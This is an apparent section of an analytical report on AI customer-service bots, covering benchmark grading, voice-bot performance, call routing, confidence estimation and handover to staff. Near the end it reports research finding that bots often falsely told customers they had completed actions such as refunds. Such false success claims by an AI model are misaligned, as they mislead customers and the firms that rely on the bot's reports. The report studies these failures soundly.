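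The low figure also depends on automated grading. Fixed rules check things like the order of steps, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks whether the bot gave the required notices and avoided improper promises. A conversation fails if the bot breaks any requirement, however minor. Of the 466 conversations with a correct result but a faulty procedure, 329 failed only because of the language model's grading.

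To check those verdicts, an expert reviewed 120 conversations and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The expert confirmed 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts but rejected 10 of its 33 passing ones. The judge was therefore more often too lenient than too strict, so excessive strictness is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra made little difference. On the 720 conversations that both models judged, the share that met both standards rose from 13.9% to 14.7%.

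This check may overstate the judge's accuracy on new conversations, because Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 conversations to refine it. All 120 came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. Two models from the same developer could also share misreadings.

Some requirements are also stricter than the law. One insurance rule requires the bot to read a summary of the customer's policy before it checks whether the caller has authority to report a claim. An insurer might organise the work that way, but no regulation cited for the rule prescribes that order. Bots broke the rule in 47 of the 466 conversations. They also received policy instructions but did not necessarily see the full checklist that the judge used.

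Most importantly for the question of replacement, Yu and colleagues tested only models, not human representatives, who also forget notices and skip steps. A bot that met every requirement in 20% of conversations would be somewhat worse than a bank's staff if they did so in 30%, but unusable if they did so in 95%. To find out how often its staff meet every requirement, the bank would have to mark its recorded calls against the same checklist.

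### Bots that a firm builds for itself

Defenders of service bots can argue that benchmarks underestimate the bots firms use, because a benchmark usually tests a general model with a standard set of instructions. A firm can adapt its bot to its own procedures, limit it to the customer requests it handles well, and add ordinary software that blocks certain mistakes.

Cuadron and colleagues found that failures in τ-bench depended mostly on actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, enough to take a bot from a 90% chance of success to about 26%. An extra or missing lookup cut the odds by only 19%. Part of the difference comes from the marking, which is based on the final database, since a lookup can't alter it. But the result does show that safeguards are worth adding for actions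 that make changes.

They then added safeguards at those points, without retraining the model. Before each change, a second model gives the bot the relevant rules and generates a plain description of the change for the customer to confirm. It also shortens the conversation history so that old details don't interfere with the bot's responses. With these additions, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose 28% from its earlier level on the airline tasks and 11% on the retail tasks. Claude's rose 9% and 7%, respectively.

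Balaji and colleagues, who gave the loan application example, found something similar with JourneyBench, their benchmark of procedures with ordered steps. GPT-4o-mini followed procedures better than the larger GPT-4o when the surrounding software kept track of the steps.

Asking customers to confirm proposed changes may help less with real customers than it did in Cuadron and colleagues' test. The simulated customer in that test checks each change against its instructions, while a real customer may say yes without paying attention.

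Safeguards also protect only against the mistakes that someone has anticipated. The bots in CXBench already had such a safeguard. They could draft a dispute or a claim, but the software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. When Yu and colleagues removed this control and left the control's own rules out of the marking, GPT-5.4 met both standards in 18.3% of conversations, compared with 20.8% with the control in place, a difference small enough to be chance. The control ensured that customers confirmed what the bot submitted, but made no clear difference to whether the bot gave them the notices they were entitled to.

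A bank could go further and have its software read out the Regulation E notice in every call where it applies, so that the bot couldn't leave it out. Other requirements are harder to turn into a fixed step. For example, a ban on promising customers that they will win a dispute applies to everything the bot says.

As a firm fixes more steps in advance, its bot becomes more like older scripted bots and suits fewer contacts. On Taobao, fewer than one chat in ten was standardised enough for the bot that could take actions. A carefully restricted bot may well handle its contacts more reliably than its benchmark score suggests, yet still leave most contacts to people.

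## How phone calls differ from text chats for a bot

τ-bench and the other tests described so far use typed conversations. On the phone, a bot also has to recognise speech over a poor line, judge when to talk, and reply quickly. In March 2026 the best voice bot solved 38% of a set of customer-service tasks in realistic audio, while a text model solved 85%. By December the leading voice systems scored roughly 75% to 83% on tests of the same family, so a firm that tried a phone bot in 2025 learned little about what one can do now.

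### What the phone line adds

A standard phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that range. Street noise, a weak mobile signal or an unfamiliar accent makes the words even harder to recognise. A customer in a text chat can paste in a booking reference instead of reading it aloud.

Speech-recognition errors matter most in names, codes and email addresses, because one wrong character is enough to make a lookup fail. A bot that gets each character right 97% of the time gets a whole six-character reference right only 83% of the time. Jain and Kumar warn in *Entity Exchange in the Wild* that such errors can make a contact centre's software fail to verify a caller or write the wrong details into a database. Firms can avoid some of these errors by matching the caller's phone number to an account or asking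 the caller to enter digits on the keypad, as phone menus already do.

Timing is also harder on the phone. Someone typing to a bot may not mind waiting ten seconds, but speakers usually leave gaps of only a few hundred milliseconds between turns (Baali and Raj, *Inquesto Score*, 2026). In that time a bot may need to look up an order and apply a refund policy. It also has to tell whether a silent caller has finished or is looking for a bank card, and whether "mm-hmm" means yes or just "go on".

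### Three ways to build a voice bot

Suppose a caller says, "Move me to the Friday flight", pauses, and adds, "Sorry, Saturday."

In a chained system, speech recognition turns the words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The language model starts only after a small program called a turn detector detects that the caller has finished. If the detector mistakes a pause for the end of the caller's turn, the model starts working on an incomplete request. Making the detector wait longer reduces these errors but delays every reply. A firm can put any text model in the chain and inspect the text at each stage, but each stage adds delay, and the transcript leaves out the caller's tone.

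Baali and Raj built a chained bot for billing questions and ran 306 simulated calls on each of 13 configurations. With one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, making the bot wait for 1.1 seconds of silence before replying, instead of 0.4, raised the share of successful calls from 24% to 45%, because the bot interrupted less and responded to fewer half-finished requests.

A call could also fail because the bot replied too slowly. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have passed 66% of its calls if timing had not counted, the best result of any configuration on that measure. It passed 26%, mostly because a reply took longer than three seconds. Baali and Raj reached the model through an institutional gateway, which contributed to the delay, so a firm with a faster connection could do better. Across all configurations, a third of the failed calls failed only on timing, a problem that would not show up in a transcript.

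A single speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so it can respond sooner and use tone. However, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's earlier systems of this kind still relied on a turn detector. The same model also has to both hold the conversation and decide what to do, and if it reasons for long before speaking, the caller hears silence.

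OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which became available to developers in September 2026, uses a speech model that listens and talks continuously, without a turn detector, and delegates reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. If the caller changes Friday to Saturday after the text model has started searching, the speech model is still listening. It can also keep talking with the caller during the search, though Uberti and Malkani, who work on the system at OpenAI, acknowledge that there is a limit to how long a delay it can hide.

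Delegating work to a text model adds another way for the bot to make mistakes, because a caller's correction may not reach that model before it books the wrong flight. OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* therefore advises developers to trace each request from the caller's words, through the delegated work and tool calls, to the bot's final reply.

### 85% by text, 38% by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice bots on 278 retail, telecom and airline tasks from Sierra's text benchmark, using the same policies, tools and database check. The simulated customer spoke in a synthesized voice. The test software passed audio both ways in slices of a fifth of a second, so the bot and the customer could talk at the same time.

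Each bot took the test under two conditions. In the clean condition, the customers had American accents and there were no interruptions or background noise, but the audio was still phone quality. In the realistic condition, most voices had strong accents, from Bangladesh, China, India and Senegal. The software added street or indoor noise and dropped fragments of sound, and customers coughed, interrupted, and spoke to other people in the room.

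This table gives the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. For the voice bots, the first figure is for clean audio and the second for realistic audio.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice | Google, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% | 45% → 30% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% | 28% → 30% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% | 20% → 18% |
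| Average | 85% | 54% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% | 31% → 26% |

Sound explains only part of the gap between 85% and 38%. GPT-5, which scored 85%, reasons at length before it replies. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, averaged 54%, three points above the best voice bot in clean audio. Most of the 34-point gap between GPT-5 and that voice bot therefore probably came from the voice bot's weaker reasoning.

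Realistic audio then lowered the bots' scores by between 5 and 14 points. To find out why, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the retail tasks. On average, accents lowered scores by 10 points, interruptions and other untidy turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents affected some companies' bots much more than others. xAI's score fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by one point. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real callers would fare, but they show that a bot can serve some callers much worse than its average score suggests.

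The bots also made different mistakes in conversation. OpenAI's bot answered every customer and interrupted the least, but it reacted to nearly every cough and "mm-hmm" as if it were a request. Google's left about one in five customer turns unanswered. xAI's interrupted 84 times for every 100 customer turns.

### A failed identity check

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls, choosing tasks that most bots had solved by text or in clean audio. They looked for the first serious mistake in each call. In 29 calls the bot reasoned or acted wrongly, in 26 it misrecognised speech, in 12 it made something up, and in 10 it went silent or ran out of time. The simulated customer caused the other 14 failures.

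Speech recognition errors were especially harmful because they often happened during the identity check, which the bot had to complete before it could do anything else. Some bots got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out.

Identity checks can go wrong in other ways too. In one recorded example, a simulated customer called Mei Patel phones an online shop from a busy street, and Google's bot answers. She wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address.

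| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:05 | Patel explains both problems, and the bot talks over her twice. |
| 0:22 | The bot searches for a customer with an email address that Patel never gave. It finds nobody. |
| 0:24 | It tells her that the address didn't work and asks for her email, or her name and zip code. |
| 0:33 | She says she doesn't remember her email. The bot keeps talking. |
| 0:41 | She starts spelling her name. The bot interrupts to confirm her first name, and she stops after one letter of her surname. |
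| 0:53 | She spells the rest and gives her zip code. |
| 1:00 | A second search finds her account. |

The noise can't fully explain the first failed search, because the bot invented an email address before asking for one. Its later mistakes were worse. When Patel agreed to the exchange, the bot said nothing for five seconds, so she moved on to her address. The bot never made the exchange. It corrected the address on her profile, then told her it had also updated an order when it hadn't. The bot had made one of the four necessary changes when she thanked it and ended the call.

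A bot can also mishandle an identity check even when its voice-recognition tool works correctly. The billing bots in Baali and Raj's test had a tool that compared the caller's voice with the account holder's and was set to reject every impostor. Impostors still obtained account details or a change to the account 40 times in 117 calls, because the bots didn't use the tool properly. Most of the language models behind the bots were small or old, so current bots may do better.

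In the talk *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributed 94.8% of failures to weak general conversational skills rather than gaps in knowledge of a particular industry. If so, fixing these failures for an airline would also fix many of them for a bank, and progress could spread quickly between industries.

### From 30% to about 80%

*𝜏-voice*, published by the benchmark's owner, Sierra, reports that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Of that rise, 29 points came in about two months, when xAI released a speech model that reasons before it acts. This supports the view that weak reasoning caused much of the gap between voice and text.

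The 67% is for realistic audio, a condition in which xAI's earlier model scored 38%. The news site Claw Times describes the test as including noise, accents and interruptions. The newer model's exact score is less certain, because Artificial Analysis measured only 52% in its own run, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on the benchmark when it was released to developers. By December, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed that combination at 74.5%, below Gemini 4 Live at 75.0% and Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%.

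These scores are hard to compare precisely with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a revised test with 150 tasks and two synthetic caller voices, and says its scores are not comparable with the original's. It specifies accents for the original test but not for the revised one, and the leaderboard's summary table doesn't show which version produced each score. GPT-Live-1 also ran with extra instructions about delegating work. Still, a rise from 30% to around 80% is too large to be due only to these differences.

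The best systems also respond quickly. On a separate set of spoken questions, Gemini 4 Live started talking after an average of 0.39 seconds, Phonic 1.1 after 0.80 seconds, and GPT-Live-1 with Astra after 1.34 seconds. The first sound may not be the answer, though, because a bot can fill time by saying that it's checking.

### A harder test

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, August 2026) tests bots on service calls in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, and on guiding a pedestrian through a city. In the service calls, the customer has already tried self-service and failed. The bot can't transfer the call and has to look up the rules itself.

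Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 came first but solved only 49% of the tasks, well below its 67% on Sierra's test. Results varied widely by subject. Another system, GPT-Realtime-2.1, solved 67% of the travel tasks and 20% of the banking ones. The two best systems were also inconsistent, solving only about half as many tasks on all three attempts as on a single attempt.

The five bots tested misrecognised about one word in six when callers gave credentials over a simulated phone line. Even the best bot got 10% wrong. The bots also made mistakes unrelated to sound. In travel, where the right response was usually to change nothing, four of the five made unnecessary tool calls in over 70% of conversations.

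Bhosale and colleagues did not test GPT-Live-1, Gemini 4 Live or Phonic 1.1, so 49% is probably below what the best systems can do now. But their test and τ-Voice are both easier for bots than real calls in one respect, because tools return results almost instantly. A real airline's booking system may take several seconds, and the bot has to keep the caller on the line while it waits.

### Bots and real callers

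In a second test by Artificial Analysis, the bots talk live with people instead of simulated customers. Each person is given a made-up errand, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. GPT-Live-1 with Astra completes 88% of these tasks and Grok Voice 3.0 completes 95%.

OpenAI's model from August 2025 completes 90% of the short errands, although it solved only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. Even that older model could evidently handle real human speech when the errand was short. The results exclude conversations in which the participant strayed from the task, so a bot would face more confusion on real calls.

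Some companies already use these systems with real customers. Claw Times reports that Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 handles live calls for Starlink, the satellite internet service. In OpenAI's announcement, Yelp's chief technology officer describes "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" for calls about reservations and food orders. Both are favorable accounts from product launches, and neither includes a comparison group like the one in T-Tech's trial.

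### How much of an obstacle voice still is

In 2025, bots' trouble with spoken calls was a good explanation for why companies still had people answer the phone. The bots that managers could have used instead of staff failed most calls that took several steps. Firms need time to buy, connect and test a new system, so employment figures for 2026 partly reflect those older bots.

The difficulty of handling speech is now a weak explanation for why bots have not replaced short, routine calls. It is still a stronger explanation when the bot needs an exact name or code that the caller can only say aloud, or when the system handles many callers' accents badly. A firm can test for both problems on recordings of its own calls.

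Problems specific to voice don't explain why people still handle so many typed contacts, such as most of the chats on Taobao. A phone bot that recognized speech and timed its replies perfectly would still face the same difficulties as text bots.

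## Why simple calls are hard to identify in advance

A bot can save a firm money without resolving every customer contact. If it can resolve six contacts in ten, and the firm sends it only those six, no customer is sent to a bot that can't help. This sorting matters more when the bot is worse. Firms can learn which kinds of request their bot handles well, but it is much harder to tell which kind a customer has when a call begins.

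### Short, frequent and solvable calls

People who propose to automate "the simple calls" may mean short calls, calls about common questions, or calls that a particular bot can resolve with its tools and under the firm's policy. A firm should send its bot the calls it can resolve, but the firm's phone system records only a call's length and, at best, its topic.

The length of a call doesn't reliably show whether a chatbot can resolve it. A representative may need only a minute to waive a late fee, but a bot with no authority to waive fees can't help. A bot with a good manual can guide someone through setting up a router, though this may take twenty minutes. Whether a bot can help depends largely on what the firm has built. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), a report on the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), gives the example of taxpayers who want to split their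 tax-free allowance between two jobs. They have to phone or write because the online service has no function for it.

Customers can't reliably tell which issues self-service can resolve. In a Gartner survey, self-service failed to fully resolve most of the issues that customers called "very simple".

### What the first words leave out

"Where is my order?" is a short, common question that seems ideal for a bot. Suppose an online shop's bot can read tracking records and give delivery dates, and four customers open with exactly those words.

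| What has happened | How the bot could find out | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is on its way | Tracking record | A delivery date |
| A thief took the parcel from the doorstep | Tracking record shows a delivery, and the customer denies having the parcel | An investigation and a decision about a replacement |
| The customer has moved house | Order record shows an address that the customer no longer uses | A new address and perhaps a second delivery |
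| The customer returned the goods and wants the money back | Returns record, or the customer explains | A decision about a disputed refund |

This bot can help only the first of the four customers. All four open with the same words, so even perfect analysis of those words couldn't tell them apart. The shop could do better by looking up the order before routing the call, which would identify parcels the courier has marked as delivered. But a stolen parcel and one a neighbour took in have the same tracking record, and only a conversation can distinguish them.

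In τ-Knowledge, a customer who has lost a bank card asks for a freeze, but the bank's rules and records show that the card should be cancelled.

### Menus, classifiers and confidence scores

Callers using a phone menu have to match their problem to the firm's categories. Some choose the wrong category or can't find one that fits. HMRC estimates that 9% of its calls in 2023–24 went to the wrong place and needed a transfer, according to the National Audit Office.

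An intent classifier is a program that assigns what customers say in their own words to a type of request, such as "refund" or "change of address". The firm decides which types go to the bot. AT&T tried this on live calls around 2000. Its system asked callers how it could help and sorted their answers into 14 types of task, plus "other". One caller wanted to know how much the bill was. The system classified this as a request to charge a call to another number, asked for that number, and put a call through.

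Language models are much better than search alone at matching a customer's question to the right help entry. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that searches a firm's help entries. The top search result was right about 57% of the time. When a language model read the results and chose one, it was right about 81% of the time. The model still chose the wrong entry for about one question in five, and even a better classifier can use only what the customer has already said.

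The third method is to estimate the chance that the bot will solve a particular contact, and to send the bot only contacts that score above some threshold. The bot itself often makes the estimate. Of the three methods, this one is closest to what a firm needs because it estimates solvability directly. But a low estimate at the start of a call may mean very little. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking bot that is uncertain at first because it doesn't yet have the dates or the budget. A question or a database lookup can remove that uncertainty.

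*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 calls from AT&T's trial to train and test a program that predicts which calls will go wrong. A call counted as going wrong if the caller hung up, a human supervisor took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. After one exchange, the program was right about 69.6% of calls, hardly better than the 67% or so it would have got by predicting success every time. It was right about 80.3% after two exchanges, and up to 87% with the whole call. Almost all of these calls had five exchanges or fewer, so a good part of the call was over by the time the prediction was useful.

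### Amazon's complexity score

The largest public attempt to measure how difficult contacts are comes from Amazon. Pi, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Contact Complexity in Customer Service*, used 450,000 chat transcripts from early 2021. They first trained a classifier to read a transcript and predict which of 152 issue codes the representative had chosen at the end of the chat. They then scored each transcript on three quantities:

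- the number of sentences that the representative wrote
- how uncertain the classifier was about the issue code
- how many of the classifier's 60 decision trees it needed before its answer settled

The combined score is a percentile, so a contact with a score of 0.95 is more complex than 95% of the others. To check the score, the researchers read 200 chats from the bottom 5% and 200 from the top 5%. Representatives had resolved 85% of the low-scoring chats and transferred 11%, compared with 26% and 62% of the high-scoring ones.

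The score evidently captures real difficulty, but it is calculated from the whole conversation, including the number of sentences the representative writes, so a firm can't use it to decide whether to involve a representative. A follow-up by Pi, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Teacher-Student Learning on Complexity in Intelligent Routing*, trained a second model to predict the score from more than 100 facts that Amazon has before a chat starts, such as the customer's purchases, earlier contacts and devices. The model was meant to find the most complex fifth of contacts. Of the contacts it flagged, 56% were in that fifth, but it found only 28% of the complex contacts.

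In a batch of 10,000 contacts with 2,000 complex ones, a model with those rates would flag 1,000, of which 560 would be complex. It would miss the other 1,440 complex contacts. If the firm gave its bot the 9,000 unflagged contacts, 16% of them would be complex, compared with 20% of the whole batch.

Amazon still benefited from these predictions. In a trial with 4,000 flagged contacts, the company sent half to ordinary representatives and half to senior ones. The senior group had 53% fewer transfers and a 13% lower handle time. Sending an easy contact to a senior representative by mistake does little harm, because the representative can still solve it. Mistakes matter more when the predictions are used to choose contacts for a bot, which may be unable to solve a complex one.

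The model would probably do better if it could also use the customer's opening message. A firm that wanted to route contacts to a bot would need a different score, because Amazon's depends on how human representatives handled the contact. In the trial, contacts with senior representatives received much lower complexity scores than similar contacts with ordinary representatives.

### The same router with a harder mix of calls

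Even an accurate router sends the bot many hard calls if most calls are hard. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 calls, and its router correctly identifies 85% of the simple calls and 85% of the hard ones.

| | 60% of calls are simple | 30% of calls are simple |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calls sent to the bot | 5,100 | 2,550 |
| Hard calls sent to the bot | 600 | 1,050 |
| Hard share of the bot's calls | 10.5% | 29.2% |
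| Simple calls sent to people | 900 | 450 |

With the harder mix, the bot receives half as many simple calls and almost twice as many hard ones, even though the router is as accurate as before. To bring the hard share back down to 10.5%, the router would have to be right about 95% of the time, making a third as many mistakes. In practice its accuracy might well fall, since the easiest calls are probably the easiest to recognise.

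A pilot can be misleading. If a firm tests its router on a phone line with many easy calls and then extends it to other lines, the bot's results can get worse even though the software hasn't changed.

### Whether the easiest calls have already gone

Customers have handled easy requests through websites, apps and phone menus for decades, so the calls that reach human agents today should be harder than the average customer request.

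Figures from HMRC fit this explanation. Customers used its online tax accounts and app 199 million times in 2022–23, up from 62 million in 2016–17. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, the number of calls its advisers answered fell by 22%, but the average handling time rose by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, so total handling time fell by only 6%.

The National Audit Office offers three possible explanations for the longer calls: simple queries have moved online, advisers have become less efficient, or customers raise more issues once they finally get through. The loss of simple calls probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, the calls that disappeared would have averaged only about three minutes, which is very short for a tax query that includes an identity check.

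HMRC also believes that many easy calls remain. It estimates that customers could have dealt with 66% of their calls online in 2023–24, for example when they wanted a tax code or a National Insurance number. That estimate doesn't account for people who need help to use digital services, but some of the other callers didn't know about the online services. In late 2022 only 29% of customers had heard of the online tax accounts. But when the auditors tested HMRC's digital assistant, about half of their sample queries would still have needed an adviser.

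The share of easy calls therefore depends on how good a firm's website is and how many customers know about it. A firm with a poor website gets more easy calls that a bot could handle, but it could also prevent many of them by improving the website.

### Accepting only some contacts

A firm can compensate for a weak bot by making it more selective. In selective prediction, a system takes only the cases it is likely to get right and declines the rest. The share it takes is its coverage. Raising the confidence threshold for taking a case lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are reasonably accurate, also lowers the error rate among the cases it takes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an extension called learning to defer, in which the system passes declined cases to an expert.

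The right threshold for escalating to a person depends on what mistakes cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a wrong decision with the cost of a person's time. If a representative costs $6 per contact and a wrong refund costs $60, the bot should act only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. The models in that study differed in how readily they escalated, so switching models may change how many contacts reach a firm's staff.

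How much a firm gains by declining contacts depends on whether the bot's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contact the bot solved had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen contact it failed. A value of 1 means that every success scored above every failure, 0.5 means that the scores separate the two no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that failures tended to score higher than successes.

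AUROC differs from calibration, which measures whether contacts given an 80% chance of success are solved 80% of the time. A bot that solves 80% of contacts and reports 80% confidence for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence can't be used to separate the contacts it will solve from those it won't.

The next table gives failure rates at different values for a bot that solves 80% of all contacts. These are the rates among the contacts that the bot accepts, assuming that the confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

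| AUROC | Bot accepts everything | Bot accepts the most confident 80% | Bot accepts the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.68 | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 10% | 4% |

At 0.68, the firm gives up half of the bot's work and the bot still fails on about one contact in eight.

### How well models predict their own failures

An AUROC of 0.68 is realistic for a good model. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, which covers the 26 sound airline tasks, lists AUROC for 13 systems that rated their own confidence. The values range from 0.42 to 0.75, and the system that solves the most tasks has 0.68. The individual values are uncertain because there are so few tasks. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which analyses models released up to mid-2026, found that recent models generally separate their successes from their failures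 better than older ones on these tasks. Their calibration has also improved noticeably.

Results also vary by type of service. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models, several of them small, on the τ²-bench tasks. When they asked each model whether it had succeeded, AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 for telecom tasks, 0.59 to 0.71 for retail, and 0.23 to 0.66 for airline. Some models therefore tended to be more confident on the airline tasks they failed than on those they completed. Oh and colleagues tested two other models with several kinds of confidence score and found values between 0.47 and 0.69.

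Some methods do better. Bouchard and Chauhan also ran each task three more times and measured how closely the runs agreed, which gave an AUROC as high as 0.87 in one case and as low as 0.34 in another. However, a firm can't do this on live calls, because the customer would have to repeat the same conversation four times. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines several warning signs, such as repetition by the bot and mismatches between its actions and the results its tools return. It scored 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.29 to 0.68 for the models' own confidence.

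Most of these figures describe complete conversations, whereas a firm would like a warning near the start. Tayebati and colleagues report that their score flagged 97% of one model's failed retail conversations within the first fifth, but they don't report how many successful conversations it flagged equally early. A program that flagged every conversation immediately would catch 100% of the failures. The score's AUROC for the same model and tasks was only 0.67, so there were probably many false alarms.

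### Hard requests and failed attempts

A prediction that the bot will fail can rest on evidence that the request is always hard for it, or that something has gone wrong in this attempt at a request it usually handles well. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show that a predictor can score well just by spotting hard requests.

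The paper illustrates this with two programming tasks that an AI system attempted ten times each. The system solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by how often the system solved that task has an AUROC of 0.90 across the twenty attempts, but it can't predict which attempt at the easier task will fail.

Most of their data comes from programming, where early predictions of whether an attempt would fail were at or just above chance (AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55). Predictions improved later in the attempt. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found something similar for long research tasks, in which an AI system often abandons one line of search for another. The system's stated confidence became much more informative after the last switch.

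Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined 10,832 attempts at customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The bots' results on other attempts at the same task were a good predictor of whether an attempt would succeed, with a typical AUROC of about 0.86, better than most of the confidence scores above. Still, in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of service, the same bot solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. The researchers did not test early warnings during these conversations, so the low values from programming may not carry over exactly.

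A firm could record which requests its bot usually solves. But callers' requests don't come labeled by type, as the tasks in a benchmark do. To use its records, the firm first has to find out whether a caller who asks "Where is my order?" has a late parcel or a disputed refund.

Asking the model to estimate its chances before it starts doesn't solve this problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI systems predicted 77% success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Their estimates before starting did tend to separate successes from failures somewhat better than their reviews afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found overconfidence in models that could accept or decline each of a series of jobs.

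### Letting the bot take every call

A firm could avoid sorting calls in advance by starting every caller with a bot, which would solve what it can and hand over the rest. The bot could uncover facts that come out only in conversation, for example by asking whether the parcel arrived and looking up the order, before deciding what to do with the call. A hard call would then start with a few questions from the bot and would not count as a routing mistake. Better models strengthen the case for this approach because they can solve more of the calls and ask better questions about the others.

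Letting the bot try each call first and hand over those it can't solve is probably the best way to deal with the difficulty of sorting, and is much more promising than sorting calls by the customer's first words. It also removes the need for narrow eligibility rules, such as those that limited Taobao's acting bot to fewer than one chat in ten. But the firm still has to separate the calls the bot can solve from those it can't. It does so later, with more information, and the bot has to recognise when it is stuck.

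Bots often don't acknowledge that they can't finish a task. Advani (2026) studied 9,876 τ²-bench conversations by models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the bot told the customer it had done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. This happened in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. The bot acknowledged that it couldn't finish in only 38% of the airline failures and 28% of the retail ones.

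Some of these may not have been real failures, because Sierra later corrected errors in the airline and retail tasks. The rate ranged from 13% of failures to 79% depending on the model, so a firm can reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully.

In telecom, the bot wrongly claimed success in only 3% of the tasks it failed, probably because the customer in those tasks can check at once whether the phone works. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may not find out for weeks whether that is true. Having the bot hand a call to a person when it gets stuck therefore suits technical support better than refunds or disputes, unless the firm has another way to check the result.

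A second language model that reads the transcript does not reliably detect a bot's false claims. Advani tried five models with five sets of instructions, and none had an AUROC above 0.65. A much simpler program, trained on the wording of conversations already marked as successes or false claims, reached 0.83 on new tasks. To train one for its own service, a firm would first have to find many of its bot's false claims. The firm could also use ordinary software to confirm that a refund exists before the bot mentions it, which would catch missing refunds but not refunds that break the firm's rules.

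The bot also has to hand over the call before it does anything that a representative can't undo, and before the customer gives up. Handing over too many calls causes problems too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a program that stepped in when it predicted that an AI system would fail. Even accurate predictions can do harm if stepping in disrupts attempts that would have succeeded. If the bot hands over a call needlessly, a representative can still finish it, but the firm pays for staff time it could have saved.

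The firm needs representatives free to take over calls the bot can't solve. Christian Terwiesch, who studies operations at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that AI tools get firms about 80% of the way, and that keeping a person in the loop for the rest is expensive and makes the workflow more complicated than before. If only 30% of calls are simple, a bot that takes every call but solves only the simple ones leaves representatives with 7,000 of every 10,000 calls, including most of the long ones.

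## When a bot should hand a customer to a person

A bot that takes every call has to pass some of them to a person, before the customer gets angry but not so early that representatives do work the bot could have done. Services faced this decision long before bots existed, for example when a nurse sees a patient before a doctor does. Operations researchers have studied when to pass someone on.

### What a gatekeeper should attempt

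A gatekeeper is a first level of service that solves the problems it can and refers the rest to a more expensive expert. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and is less likely to solve the more complex ones. It uses the costs of the two levels to calculate what share of customers the gatekeeper should refer.

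In a simplified version, suppose an attempt by the gatekeeper costs $2 and an expert costs $10. Trying the gatekeeper first costs $2, plus $10 if the attempt fails, so on average it is cheaper than going straight to the expert if the gatekeeper's chance of success is above 20%. A bot's attempt might cost the firm only 20 cents, which would lower the threshold to 2%, so the bot should try almost everything.

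That calculation leaves out the customer's time and the harm from a wrong answer. Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005) include both in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*. They find that when waiting is costly, a firm should let customers go straight to an expert unless its gatekeepers are highly skilled.

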